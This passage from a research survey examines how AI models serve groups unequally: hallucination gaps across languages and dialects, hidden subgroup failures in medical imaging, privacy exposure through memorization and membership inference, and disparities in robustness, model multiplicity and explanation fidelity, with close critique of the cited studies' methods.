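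The language of the request explains part of the gap. When the researchers asked in English for a biography in a low-resource language, the mean score rose from 47.6% to 56.9%, and the gap with English fell from 24 points to 17. Since the biographies were of the same people, the models had learned some of the relevant facts but failed to use them when asked in the low-resource language. The comparison is not exact, because the two sets of answers that passed the language check differ somewhat.

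Transcription is easier to check because the text can be compared with the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's speech model Whisper contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken. Of these, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy, treats an invented threat like any other wrong words, so the researchers had to count inventions separately. Whisper invented more for people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech, and the researchers linked this to longer stretches without speech in those speakers' recordings. This could affect anyone who pauses often, even if the model represents their group well.

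Later work on text finds similar gaps. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested models for statements that contradict or go beyond a text they were given. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, produced at least one such statement in up to 60% of its answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Larger open models did better, but their rates were still higher in lower-resource languages. As with Luxembourgish, a gap for Icelandic is mainly evidence about the effect of a language's rarity. The detectors used to find these statements were trained on artificial examples and may work less well in Icelandic, which could explain part of the gap.

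Refusals can also distort such comparisons, because a model invents nothing when it declines to answer. *FactNet* (2026) therefore counts wrong answers only among questions a model did not refuse. GPT-4o refused 2.1% of questions in the first of three language tiers and 3.5% in the third, a difference too small to hide a large gap.

A collection of outputs can misdescribe a group even when no single output is wrong. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models, including Gemini-3-Flash, simulate 28,800 psychiatric patients from 120 demographic groups. Of the patients with elevated symptoms, 97.3% met a formal diagnostic rule. But on a depression scale from 0 to 24, the average score of every simulated group that Keough could compare with US survey data was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high.

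The errors also changed the differences between groups, which checking patients one at a time would not reveal. Low-income adults score 2.0 points above high-income adults in the survey, but about 4.8 points above them in the simulations. Part of this increase is because the simulated low-income patients were on Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer Americans, and real low-income people on Medicaid score 3.3 points above high-income adults. Black adults score 0.3 points above white adults in the survey, but slightly below them in the simulations.

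### What averages over labelled groups hide

Developers can compare accuracy only between groups for which they have labels. A chest X-ray model may be equally accurate for women and men but fail for patients with pacemakers, and developers can't measure that failure if nobody recorded who has one.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for such groups automatically. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. A second, general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into an embedding, and an algorithm clustered the images by these embeddings and the first model's predictions. This produced 15 subgroups among 22,281 test images.

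Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these discovered subgroups, but only from 0.83 (Black patients) to 0.91 (patients under 60) across groups defined by sex, age and race. Adding other recorded attributes, such as further diseases and the angle of the X-ray, widened the second range to 0.80 to 0.94, still less than half the spread across the discovered subgroups.

Bissoto and colleagues caution that differences in prevalence may explain part of this. An enlarged heart was present in 8% of images in one subgroup and 61% in another. Across the whole test set, the model detected 47% of enlarged hearts (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 94% of normal ones (its specificity). With those two rates held constant, accuracy would be

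- 0.08 × 0.47 + 0.92 × 0.94 ≈ 0.90 at a prevalence of 8%
- 0.61 × 0.47 + 0.39 × 0.94 ≈ 0.65 at a prevalence of 61%.

Prevalence alone could therefore produce most of the observed range. The researchers respond that measures independent of prevalence also varied, with sensitivity ranging from 0.10 to 0.98 and AUROC, a measure of ranking, from 0.67 to 0.89.

This answer is only partly convincing, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the subgroups. In the least accurate subgroup, the model called almost every image positive (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.02). That subgroup is therefore close to a list of the model's positive predictions, about 61% of which were correct. Grouping images with similar predictions also tends to lower AUROC, which measures how well the predictions rank positive images above negative ones.

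In another subgroup, mostly men with a high body-mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. A different subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that subgroup raised the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 separately labelled images.

Accuracy can also hide which kinds of errors a group suffers. The model was least accurate for Black patients, but it detected 60% of their enlarged hearts, compared with 43% for white patients. It also raised more false alarms for Black patients. Which group is worse off depends on whether a missed disease or an unnecessary follow-up does more harm.

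### Whether gaps shrink as models improve

Suppose a model answers wrongly 20% of the time for group A and 30% for group B, and its successor does so 2% and 6% of the time. The absolute gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 4, while the ratio of error rates has doubled from 1.5 to 3. Both groups get more accurate answers than before, but a larger share of the remaining errors falls on B.

The absolute gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is shrinking. *M-GATE* (2026) compares translation scores with model release dates across 82 model configurations. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones, so the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages. The gap narrowed partly because high-resource scores, already at 0.82, had little room to rise. If the distance from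 a perfect score counts as error, which is a rough approximation for translation, the ratio of low-resource to high-resource error also fell a little, from 3.7 to 3.3.

Even when a model is almost always correct in the best-resourced languages, its error rate can be many times higher in others. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Gemma 3 erred 1.4% of the time in the best-resourced languages and 33.3% of the time in the least-resourced ones, about 24 times as often.

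Yang's results on dialects show how the two measures can disagree. They compare two ways of using the same model, not changes over time, but step-by-step reasoning made every model more accurate in both varieties of English. The ratios below come from Yang's accuracy figures.

| Model | Gap, direct answers (points) | Gap, step by step (points) | Error ratio, direct answers | Error ratio, step by step |
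|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2.9 | 4.4 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.2 | 5.7 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-3, larger model | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

The error ratio rose in all eight models, though only slightly in the larger Gemma. Reasoning reduced errors in both varieties, but by a larger share in standard English.

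A better model can also have a wider gap on both measures. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the gap between standard and African American English on MMLU grew from 6.8 points for GPT-3.5 to 10.7 for GPT-4, and the error ratio rose from 1.20 to 1.61. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) shows the same pattern in newer models, though only for the absolute gap. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score, 0.489, but lost more in other languages than any other model, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

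Developers publish little that would show how gaps between groups are changing. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release. They found that developers' coverage of social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that outside evaluators covered performance differences between groups more thoroughly. Tracking a gap therefore depends largely on outside evaluators asking each new model the same questions.

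## Unequal exposure of private data

Developers often train models on private data, and the models can reveal some of it. A model may reproduce a phone number exactly, or its outputs may only show that a certain person's record was in the training data. A privacy disparity is a difference between groups in how exposed their data are to either kind of leak. Farnadi and colleagues attribute such disparities to memorization, which they trace to poor representation.

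### Why models memorize rare records

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measured how far a model memorizes a record's label by comparing training with and without that record:

memorization = P(correct label, trained with the record) − P(correct label, trained without it).

In an invented example, a model classifies skin photographs. Removing one of ten thousand pictures of ordinary moles from the training data barely changes how often the model classifies that picture correctly, so memorization of it is close to 0. But if the model classifies the only picture of a rare condition correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, memorization is 0.80.

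Feldman's theory explains why even the best training method would memorize some records. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and most rare. Pictures of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles. In a dataset of *n* records, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Remembering the label of such a record helps with similar cases later if its subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, but not if the subpopulation is so rare that no similar case is likely to turn up. A single record does not show which is true, so a method can memorize the useful labels only by memorizing useless ones too.

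Fitting one-of-a-kind records can improve accuracy substantially. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 records come from 50,000 subpopulations, and each subpopulation's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the records are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to the expected error, where *n* is the number of records. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses blindly on these records gets a tenth of them right, so it loses about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest achievable error in this example is about 15%.

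So a model can memorize rare records even when its embeddings have no defect. But the theory assumes that the model cannot predict a record's label from the other records. Better embeddings could make more labels predictable, so the link that Farnadi and colleagues draw between representation and memorization could still hold.

The theory also implies that a small group is not always exposed, because five hundred records may contain far fewer one-off cases if they closely resemble each other than if they vary. Feldman notes that the subpopulations need not match categories people would recognise, because they depend on which records the model treats as similar.

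Memorizing a label is also less serious than memorizing a whole record, because a model may have learned the diagnosis for one photograph without being able to reproduce the photograph. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. Later work has mostly extended the argument. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

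### Membership inference and misleading averages

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to have slightly higher confidence on records they were trained on, so the attacker submits the record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models, some trained on the record and some not.

The attacker must already have at least part of a person's record, so the attack mainly reveals that the person was in the dataset. That alone can be sensitive. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer.

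To measure the exposure of one record, researchers train many models, half of them with the record and half without. The record's AUROC is the probability that a model from the first half is more confident about it than a model from the second. If the confidence values, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, then

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

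where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With both standard deviations at 1, a difference of 0.1 between the means gives an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. A difference of 3 gives 0.98.

Most audits pool all records into a single figure. Suppose an attack has an AUROC of 0.50 on 990 of 1,000 patients and 0.99 on the other ten. The average is 0.505, which looks like good privacy for everyone, although an attacker could identify ten people almost without error.

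### An audit of medical models

Knolle and colleagues published their audit in *Nature* in June 2026. It covers seven datasets of real patients.

| Dataset | Records used | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest findings |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 findings |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
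| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | No tumour, benign or malignant |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Seven categories of eye health |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models of about 1.5 million parameters, each on a random half of the patients. They trained more sets of 200 models to study larger models and privacy protection. Each patient's score was the highest AUROC among their records, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

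Every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients, even though the pooled figures stayed close to chance. Taking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result a little, but with 200 models the standard error of a score near 0.5 is only about 0.04, far too small to give an unexposed patient a score of 0.95.

To compare groups, the researchers checked whether the most exposed 1% of records had the same make-up as the whole dataset. In the emergency data, records of Black patients were 31% more common in this 1% than in the whole dataset. Records of patients with a cancer diagnosis were 18% more common, and those of patients on Medicaid were 126% more common. This means about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were among the most exposed, compared with 1% of all records.

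The largest differences were in medical data. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were over-represented by 1,179% in the most exposed 1%, which contained roughly one in eight of them. Images of extremely dense breasts were over-represented by 755%. The models were trained only to classify breast density, without any tumour labels.

Large excesses occurred mostly in groups that contributed less than a fifth of a dataset's records, and the correlation between a group's size and its excess was weak to moderate. Knolle and colleagues conclude that group size explains at least part of the differences. These results are evidence about rarity more than about social disadvantage, because women with very dense breasts are rare in the data but not marginalized. For Medicaid patients, the comparison cannot separate the effect of poverty from the effect of unusual records. The researchers also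 caution that differences in breast density probably distort the comparison by race in the mammography data.

Larger models exposed more patients. The table gives the share of skin images with an AUROC of 0.95 or more, counting each image as one patient because the dataset does not identify patients.

| Model | Image size (pixels) | Share highly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2, small network | 64 × 64 | 0 |
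| WRN-40-4, larger network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16, vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16, vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute this to model capacity, but the last two rows show the same type of network with different image sizes, so the biggest jump came with more detailed images, not a larger network. The 1 in 10,000 is only one or two pictures. Exposure also rose with capacity on the CheXpert chest X-rays, though it was generally lower there.

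Attacks can require few resources. Using one publicly available model for comparison, the researchers attacked two published chest X-ray models and reached pooled AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The records inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected the hospital, though the researchers point out that a real attacker would often have the same advantage. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, complaint and vital signs. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a model, reduced exposure for all patients, but it can reduce accuracy for small groups.

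All these diagnostic models classified records and did not generate text or images, so applying the group findings to foundation models is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the same attacks work on generative models with little or no change, and the most exposed skin model started from a network pretrained on 14 million everyday images. Knolle plans to study generative health models next, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* (2026).

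The direct evidence on medical foundation models is mixed. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether such a model would reveal infectious diseases, substance abuse or mental illness in patients aged 85 and over. The study prompted the model with basic facts about a patient or up to 50 codes from the medical record, and found no memorized cases in this group. It examined only the conditions that the model predicted, so it could have missed the subtler traces that membership inference detects.

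In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues found memorization in every combination of model and dataset they fine-tuned, but the rarest class was not the most memorized. Visual distinctiveness also affected memorization. In a dataset with equally common classes, turning images grey raised their memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480. The same change to two classes of similar rarity raised memorization in one and lowered it in the other. The number of records a group has is therefore a poor guide to its exposure, as Feldman's definition of subpopulations would suggest.

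### Removing exposed records

If a few records account for most of the privacy risk, a developer might delete them. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled training images. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data to score each image's exposure, removed the 5,000 most exposed images, and repeated the process with the rest.

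The attack was set so strictly that it mistook only 0.01% of outside images for training images. With the model trained on the full dataset, it correctly identified 1.5% of the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were not on the list for removal. If deletion affected only the deleted images, the rate after retraining on those 45,000 should also have been 0.1%, a fifteenfold reduction from the original 1.5%. It was 0.6%, a reduction of about two and a half times, because removing the listed images had made some of the remaining ones easier to identify.

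Carlini and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Chance in the scores was negligible, since two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- The smaller dataset was not responsible, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before.
- Duplicate images did not explain it either, since the effect persisted after the researchers removed them.
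- Freed capacity was another possibility: without the deleted images, the model might have had more room to memorize others. But when the researchers filled that room with 5,000 unrelated images with random labels, the remaining images stayed just as exposed.

Similarity mattered because an unusual image stands out less when the data contain a few others like it, and more once those are deleted. In one case, removing ten chosen images raised the attack's success on another image from 66% to 81%. The experiment involved no demographic groups, but the same mechanism could affect people. If one of two patients with a rare condition withdraws her data, the other may become easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could request deletions to expose a chosen person.

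Retraining a language model after each deletion request would cost too much, so developers use approximate methods that adjust the existing model. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these methods work as well for rare data as for common data. Its main example uses emails from the energy company Enron. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the full collection, while 484, for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once.

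The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary emails and another on the same emails with a single change: in the 1% they planned to delete, they replaced the area code of each phone number with 484. They then deleted that 1% from both models and measured

leakage = (AUROC after deletion − AUROC after full retraining) ÷ AUROC after full retraining,

where the AUROC measures how well a membership attack separates the deleted emails from emails the model never saw. A value of 0 means that deletion worked as well as retraining. Because the two sets of emails differ only in the area code, nothing else in their content can explain a difference in leakage. Some results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, under one of the attacks were as follows.

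| Deletion method | Leakage, original code | Leakage, rare code | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.283 | 49% |
| SCRUB (push the model away from its old outputs on the deleted emails) | 0.167 | 0.251 | 50% |
| Gradient ascent (run training in reverse on the deleted emails) | 0.089 | 0.140 | 57% |
| Retrain only the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 198% |

Wei and colleagues tested six deletion methods with three attacks on three datasets, using GPT-2 and the larger Llama-2 7B. The other datasets used rare email domains and rare years of court judgments. In most combinations, leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare data. There were exceptions with Llama-2, where gradient ascent produced strongly negative values. Such values mean that the model overcorrected, which can also reveal a deletion. The overcorrection was smaller for the rare code.

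Training had created the gap before any deletion (first row of the table). SCRUB and gradient ascent left its relative size about the same. Retraining the last layers reduced the absolute gap from 0.093 to 0.053, but the relative gap grew because leakage of the ordinary emails fell almost to zero.

Wei and colleagues define a "minority" as any value that is rare in the training data, such as an Allentown phone number, which is not a social disadvantage. The experiment is strong evidence that rarity increases leakage, but it supports a conclusion about marginalized people only where their data are similarly rare. The altered emails also shared one code, so the result applies to a rare feature found in a hundred or more records, unlike Feldman's one-off records.

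### Languages and the problem of cues

In *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models memorize most in the languages with the least text, as they should if rarity alone determined exposure. They gave models the beginning of training passages in 95 languages and checked whether the models continued them exactly. A model with 13 billion parameters reproduced the next 15 tokens in only 1.56% of cases, and one with 1.3 billion did so in 0.32%.

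In one model that covers about a hundred languages, the correlation between a language's amount of text and its rate of exact memorization was only −0.13, and many low-resource languages had lower rates than high-resource ones. The pattern was clearer when the researchers compared only languages that the model represents similarly. For memorization rates *m* and amounts of text *t*, their score adds up (*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ) over all pairs of similar languages and scales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. A negative score means that the language with less text in a pair tends to be memorized more. The score for exact memorization was −0.24. When the researchers instead measured memorization using the probability that the model assigns to the true continuation, the ordinary correlation was −0.36 and the new score was −0.56.

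Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models share patterns between related languages, so more text in one language reduces memorization in the others. But two of the three models from another family, mT5, showed no such negative relation on the probability measure. Fifteen tokens also cover less text in a language with a high tokenization premium, which could make an exact continuation easier to produce.

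The choice of attack can change which language looks most exposed. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned models on medical text in English, Spanish, French and Italian. With five-word prompts, they extracted over 8,000 different passages from the Italian model and fewer than 1,000 from the English one. Yet membership inference worked best in English, with 59% accuracy, and no better than chance in French, with 50%. Each language had its own pretrained model, so some of these differences may come from the models rather than the languages.

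For personal details, there is a more basic dispute about what such tests measure. If a prompt contains the name Maria Silva and the model completes her email address as maria.silva@gmail.com, it may have memorized the address or guessed it from the name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the 95-language study, examined this problem in 32 languages. It measured the overlap between each email address or phone number and the prompt as the longest stretch of characters they shared.

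The study's largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses, or 1.08% of those tested, when given the text that preceded them in the training data. On average, 90% of a correctly completed address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50% for the others. When the overlap was 50% or less, recovery fell to almost zero in every language. In tests that supplied only a person's details, such as a name, about 80% of the recovered addresses were from Gmail, and most followed an obvious pattern. The model could also complete addresses that were not in its training data. Leakage was not systematically related to the amount of text in each language.

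These results are good evidence that earlier studies overestimated memorization, and they weaken the case that speakers of rare languages face more of it. However, excluding prompts with strong cues may also exclude some details that the model had memorized. Correct guesses can still do harm, since a stranger can use a guessed address as easily as a memorized one. They need a different remedy, because deleting Maria Silva's record will not stop a model from guessing.

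The study also found that membership inference on text with personal details reached average AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60. Luo and colleagues took this to suggest that the practical risk is limited. But Knolle and colleagues found that some patients could be identified almost perfectly even when the average was just as close to chance, and the language study did not score individual people. It also tested only pretrained models, and only through their outputs, so it does not show what happens when a hospital or company fine-tunes a model on its own records.

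### Copied or left out

Hospitals could protect patients' privacy by sharing artificial images instead of real ones, but only if the artificial images are not copies of real ones. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* tested a common type of image generator on several medical datasets. It detected memorization of about 37.2% of the patient data and identified 68.7% of the generated images as copies of patient data. More training data and smaller models reduced memorization, while training for too long increased it.

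A generator can expose patients with rare features, but it can also omit them. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, added artificial marks to training images as stand-ins for rare features such as an uncommon disease or medical device. After ordinary training, a generator could either reproduce a mark exactly, which would breach a real patient's privacy, or never produce it, which would leave such patients out of the shared data.

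A low leakage rate for a small group may mean that the generator protects the group's data, or that it rarely generates data about the group. A generator that never produces images of patients with a rare disease exposes none of those patients, but a diagnostic model trained on its images will have no examples of the disease to learn from. An audit therefore has to measure how well the generated data cover each group as well as how much they copy from the training data.

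## Unequal robustness and unequal quality of explanations

Even if a model is equally accurate for two groups and exposes nobody's records, its answers can be less dependable for one group. They may change when someone rewords a question slightly, or when a developer retrains the model on the same data. Explanations of the model's behaviour may also be less accurate for one group. Farnadi and colleagues trace all of these problems to poor representation.

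### Distance to the decision boundary

A robustness disparity is a difference between groups in how much a model's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. In a classifier, it depends on how far each group's inputs lie from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) measures the share of inputs whose shortest distance to this boundary exceeds a threshold τ. If that share is lower for one group at the same τ, small changes can alter the model's answer for a larger share of that group's inputs.

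Suppose a bank's model approves loans for applicants who score 50 or more, and it is right about 90 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 20 applicants score within 5 points of 50, compared with 60 in group B. An irrelevant change, such as a different way of writing a job title, can move a score by up to 5 points, so such changes could affect up to 20 decisions in A and 60 in B. If five of those decisions in each group were already wrong and stay wrong, and all the others flip from right to wrong, accuracy falls to 75% in A and 35% in B.

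Random changes would do less damage, because they would leave many decisions unchanged and correct some errors. An attacker who chose each change deliberately could come closer to the worst case. Developers can defend a model by training it on such attacks, though this can widen gaps in accuracy, as Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. Stability also has no value when the answer is wrong, so an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects with a score of 10 gains nothing from having a very stable result.

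Farnadi and colleagues expect models to be less robust for marginalized groups because these groups' data differ from most training data and because developers seldom test for the conditions in which these groups use a model. They also argue that limited representation makes outputs sensitive to minor changes in the input. But flattening, where a model represents different expressions as the same, does not by itself have this effect. If a model gives "he be driving" and "he driving" the same embedding, its output cannot change when a speaker replaces one with the other. The model is then too stable, since the two expressions mean different things. Poor representation causes instability only if the embeddings also change with differences that don't matter, such as spelling. A fair test of robustness therefore has to change the input without changing its meaning.

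### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, define it for any two models *h*₁ and *h*₂ by two conditions:

- δᵢ(*h*₁, *h*₂) ≤ εᵢ for every measure *i* that the developer uses to choose a model, such as accuracy
- δ_M(*h*₁, *h*₂) > ε_M for some other behaviour that matters, such as individual predictions.

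Each δ is the size of a difference between the models, and each ε is a tolerance that the researcher sets.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a small group. One model is wrong about 50 of them, a second is wrong about the other 50, and both are right about everyone else. Both models are 95% accurate overall and 50% accurate for the group, yet they disagree about every member of the group and nobody else. Each member's result therefore depends on which model the developer happened to keep.

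Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trained 65 models to classify people's perceived gender from photographs, varying the network, the training settings and the random seed. Overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. The figures for older Asian people match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the wide range may reflect a difference of only five photographs. Accuracy for a group this small would vary a lot even if the models' predictions for its members were as stable as those for everyone else.

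Counting the people whose results change avoids this problem. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) did so in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, using a small network that predicted whether Americans had high incomes. They continued training after accuracy had settled, and recorded whose prediction changed from one pass through the data to the next. Women with high incomes were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the percentage whose prediction changed was almost twice that of any other group.

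The order of the training data was the main source of this instability. Runs with the same order but different starting weights had nearly the same sequence of fairness scores (an average correlation of 0.94). Runs with the same starting weights but different orders had almost unrelated sequences (0.04). Each batch moves the decision boundary slightly to fit its records, which can change the result for people close to the boundary but not for people far from it. The network's predictions were also less certain for women with high incomes, which is consistent with their being close to the boundary.

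Women as a whole were not rare in these data, but most had lower incomes. A model that learns this pattern will tend to place high-earning women near the decision boundary. Their results may therefore be unstable because these women differ from the pattern, and not only because there are few of them.

These experiments used small, task-specific models. Repeating them with foundation models would be expensive, because training a single model of GPT-3's quality costs about $450,000, according to Ganesh, Chang and colleagues. But a chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Researchers can measure this kind of arbitrariness without training any new models.

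### One question in four voices

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, tested whether a language model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. They turned records from a standard income dataset into questions about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Llama-2-13B, a 2023 language model, rewrote each question as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking it about someone else. A second model, OpenThinker2-7B, then answered. The researchers also tested open-ended prompts, which have no correct answers.

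| Imitated asker | Accuracy | Sensitivity, income questions | Sensitivity, open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| White man | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Black woman | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Black man | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Questions imitating a Black woman's voice had the lowest accuracy and the highest sensitivity, while those imitating a Black man's voice had the highest accuracy. The accuracy gap between these two groups is 15 points, compared with 2.5 points by race and 7.5 points by sex, so reporting race and sex separately would hide most of the difference.

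Sensitivity here is the conditional entropy H(Ŷ | X, t, g), the uncertainty that remains about the answer Ŷ once the exact wording X, the task t and the group g are known. If one of two answers comes up 95% of the time for a given wording, sensitivity is about 0.29 bits. It is 0 if each wording always gets the same answer, even if the answer is always yes for one wording and always no for another. This formula therefore measures how consistent the answers to a fixed wording are, which is closer to multiplicity than to the effect of rewording.

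The study is weak evidence about how models serve Black women. It tested one small model, measured accuracy on one dataset, and reported no sample size or error bars. All four accuracies are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each came from 20 questions. In that case, the difference between 0.60 and 0.70 would be two questions.

The voices are also a model's inventions. In the published example, the Black woman's version opens with "Hey girl" and calls education "edumacation". Llama then adds an apology and a refusal to write stereotypes. OpenThinker received this apology along with the question, so its wrong answer could be a reaction to the stray text. Even an imitation without such text might not resemble how Black women write, since Wang and colleagues found that language models often portray groups as outsiders imagine them. To learn how models serve real people, researchers would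 need questions written by members of each group.

Zhong and colleagues also took a majority vote over several rewordings of each income question. This reduced the largest difference between groups' answers from 0.16 to about 0.09 on their scale. But voting only makes answers more consistent, so if a model gets most wordings of a question wrong, the majority answer will be wrong too.

### How well an explanation matches the model

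Multiplicity affects explanations as well as predictions. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi cite many studies in which the explanations for equally accurate models conflicted about which features mattered. A bank might tell a rejected applicant which changes would get her approved, but that advice could stop working if the bank replaces its model with an equally accurate one.

An explanation can also misdescribe the very model it is meant to explain. Many methods imitate a complex model with a simpler one that people can read. LIME, a popular example, makes small changes to one person's record, observes how the model's output responds, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to those responses. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure the quality of the imitation by its fidelity:

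fidelity = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*B*(*x*ᵢ), *E*(*x*ᵢ)).

Here *B* is the complex model, *E* is the explanation, and *N* is the number of records. In the simplest version, *L* is 1 if *B* and *E* give the same output and 0 otherwise. Fidelity compares the explanation with the model, not with the truth, so an explanation that matches a wrong prediction still has high fidelity. The largest fidelity gap is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it is lowest. If an explanation matches the model for 95% of all people but only 80% of that group, the gap is 15 points.

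Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, describe how such a gap could cause harm. In their example, a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant features, such as the name of the hospital, for both men and women. The explanations reveal this for men, so doctors use their own judgement. For women, the explanations wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and make more mistakes.

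Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. With LIME, the largest gap ranged from 0.1 points for a simple model of reoffending to 21.4 points for a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar. Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case, even where the gap was largest. Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on three datasets, with several measures of quality. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) were statistically significant, whereas at most about eight would be expected by chance if the comparisons were independent. On the fidelity measure that applied to every model, 11 of 36 comparisons were significant, seven of them for neural networks.

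Simple approximations are a plausible cause of these gaps. If a model's decision boundary is nearly straight where most of one group lies and curved where most of another lies, a straight line will match the model better for the first group. SHAP, another common method, had no fidelity gap when it used all of a model's features, but gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues shortened its explanations to fewer features. These causes lie partly in the explanation method, so better embeddings would not necessarily remove the gaps.

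A group's small share of the data does not explain the gaps well. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, and gaps remained after Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on equal numbers from each group. Training the models to treat groups more equally reduced most gaps. In the bar exam data, one gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, the fairer model predicted that over 99% of students would pass, and a model that makes the same prediction for almost everyone is easy to imitate.

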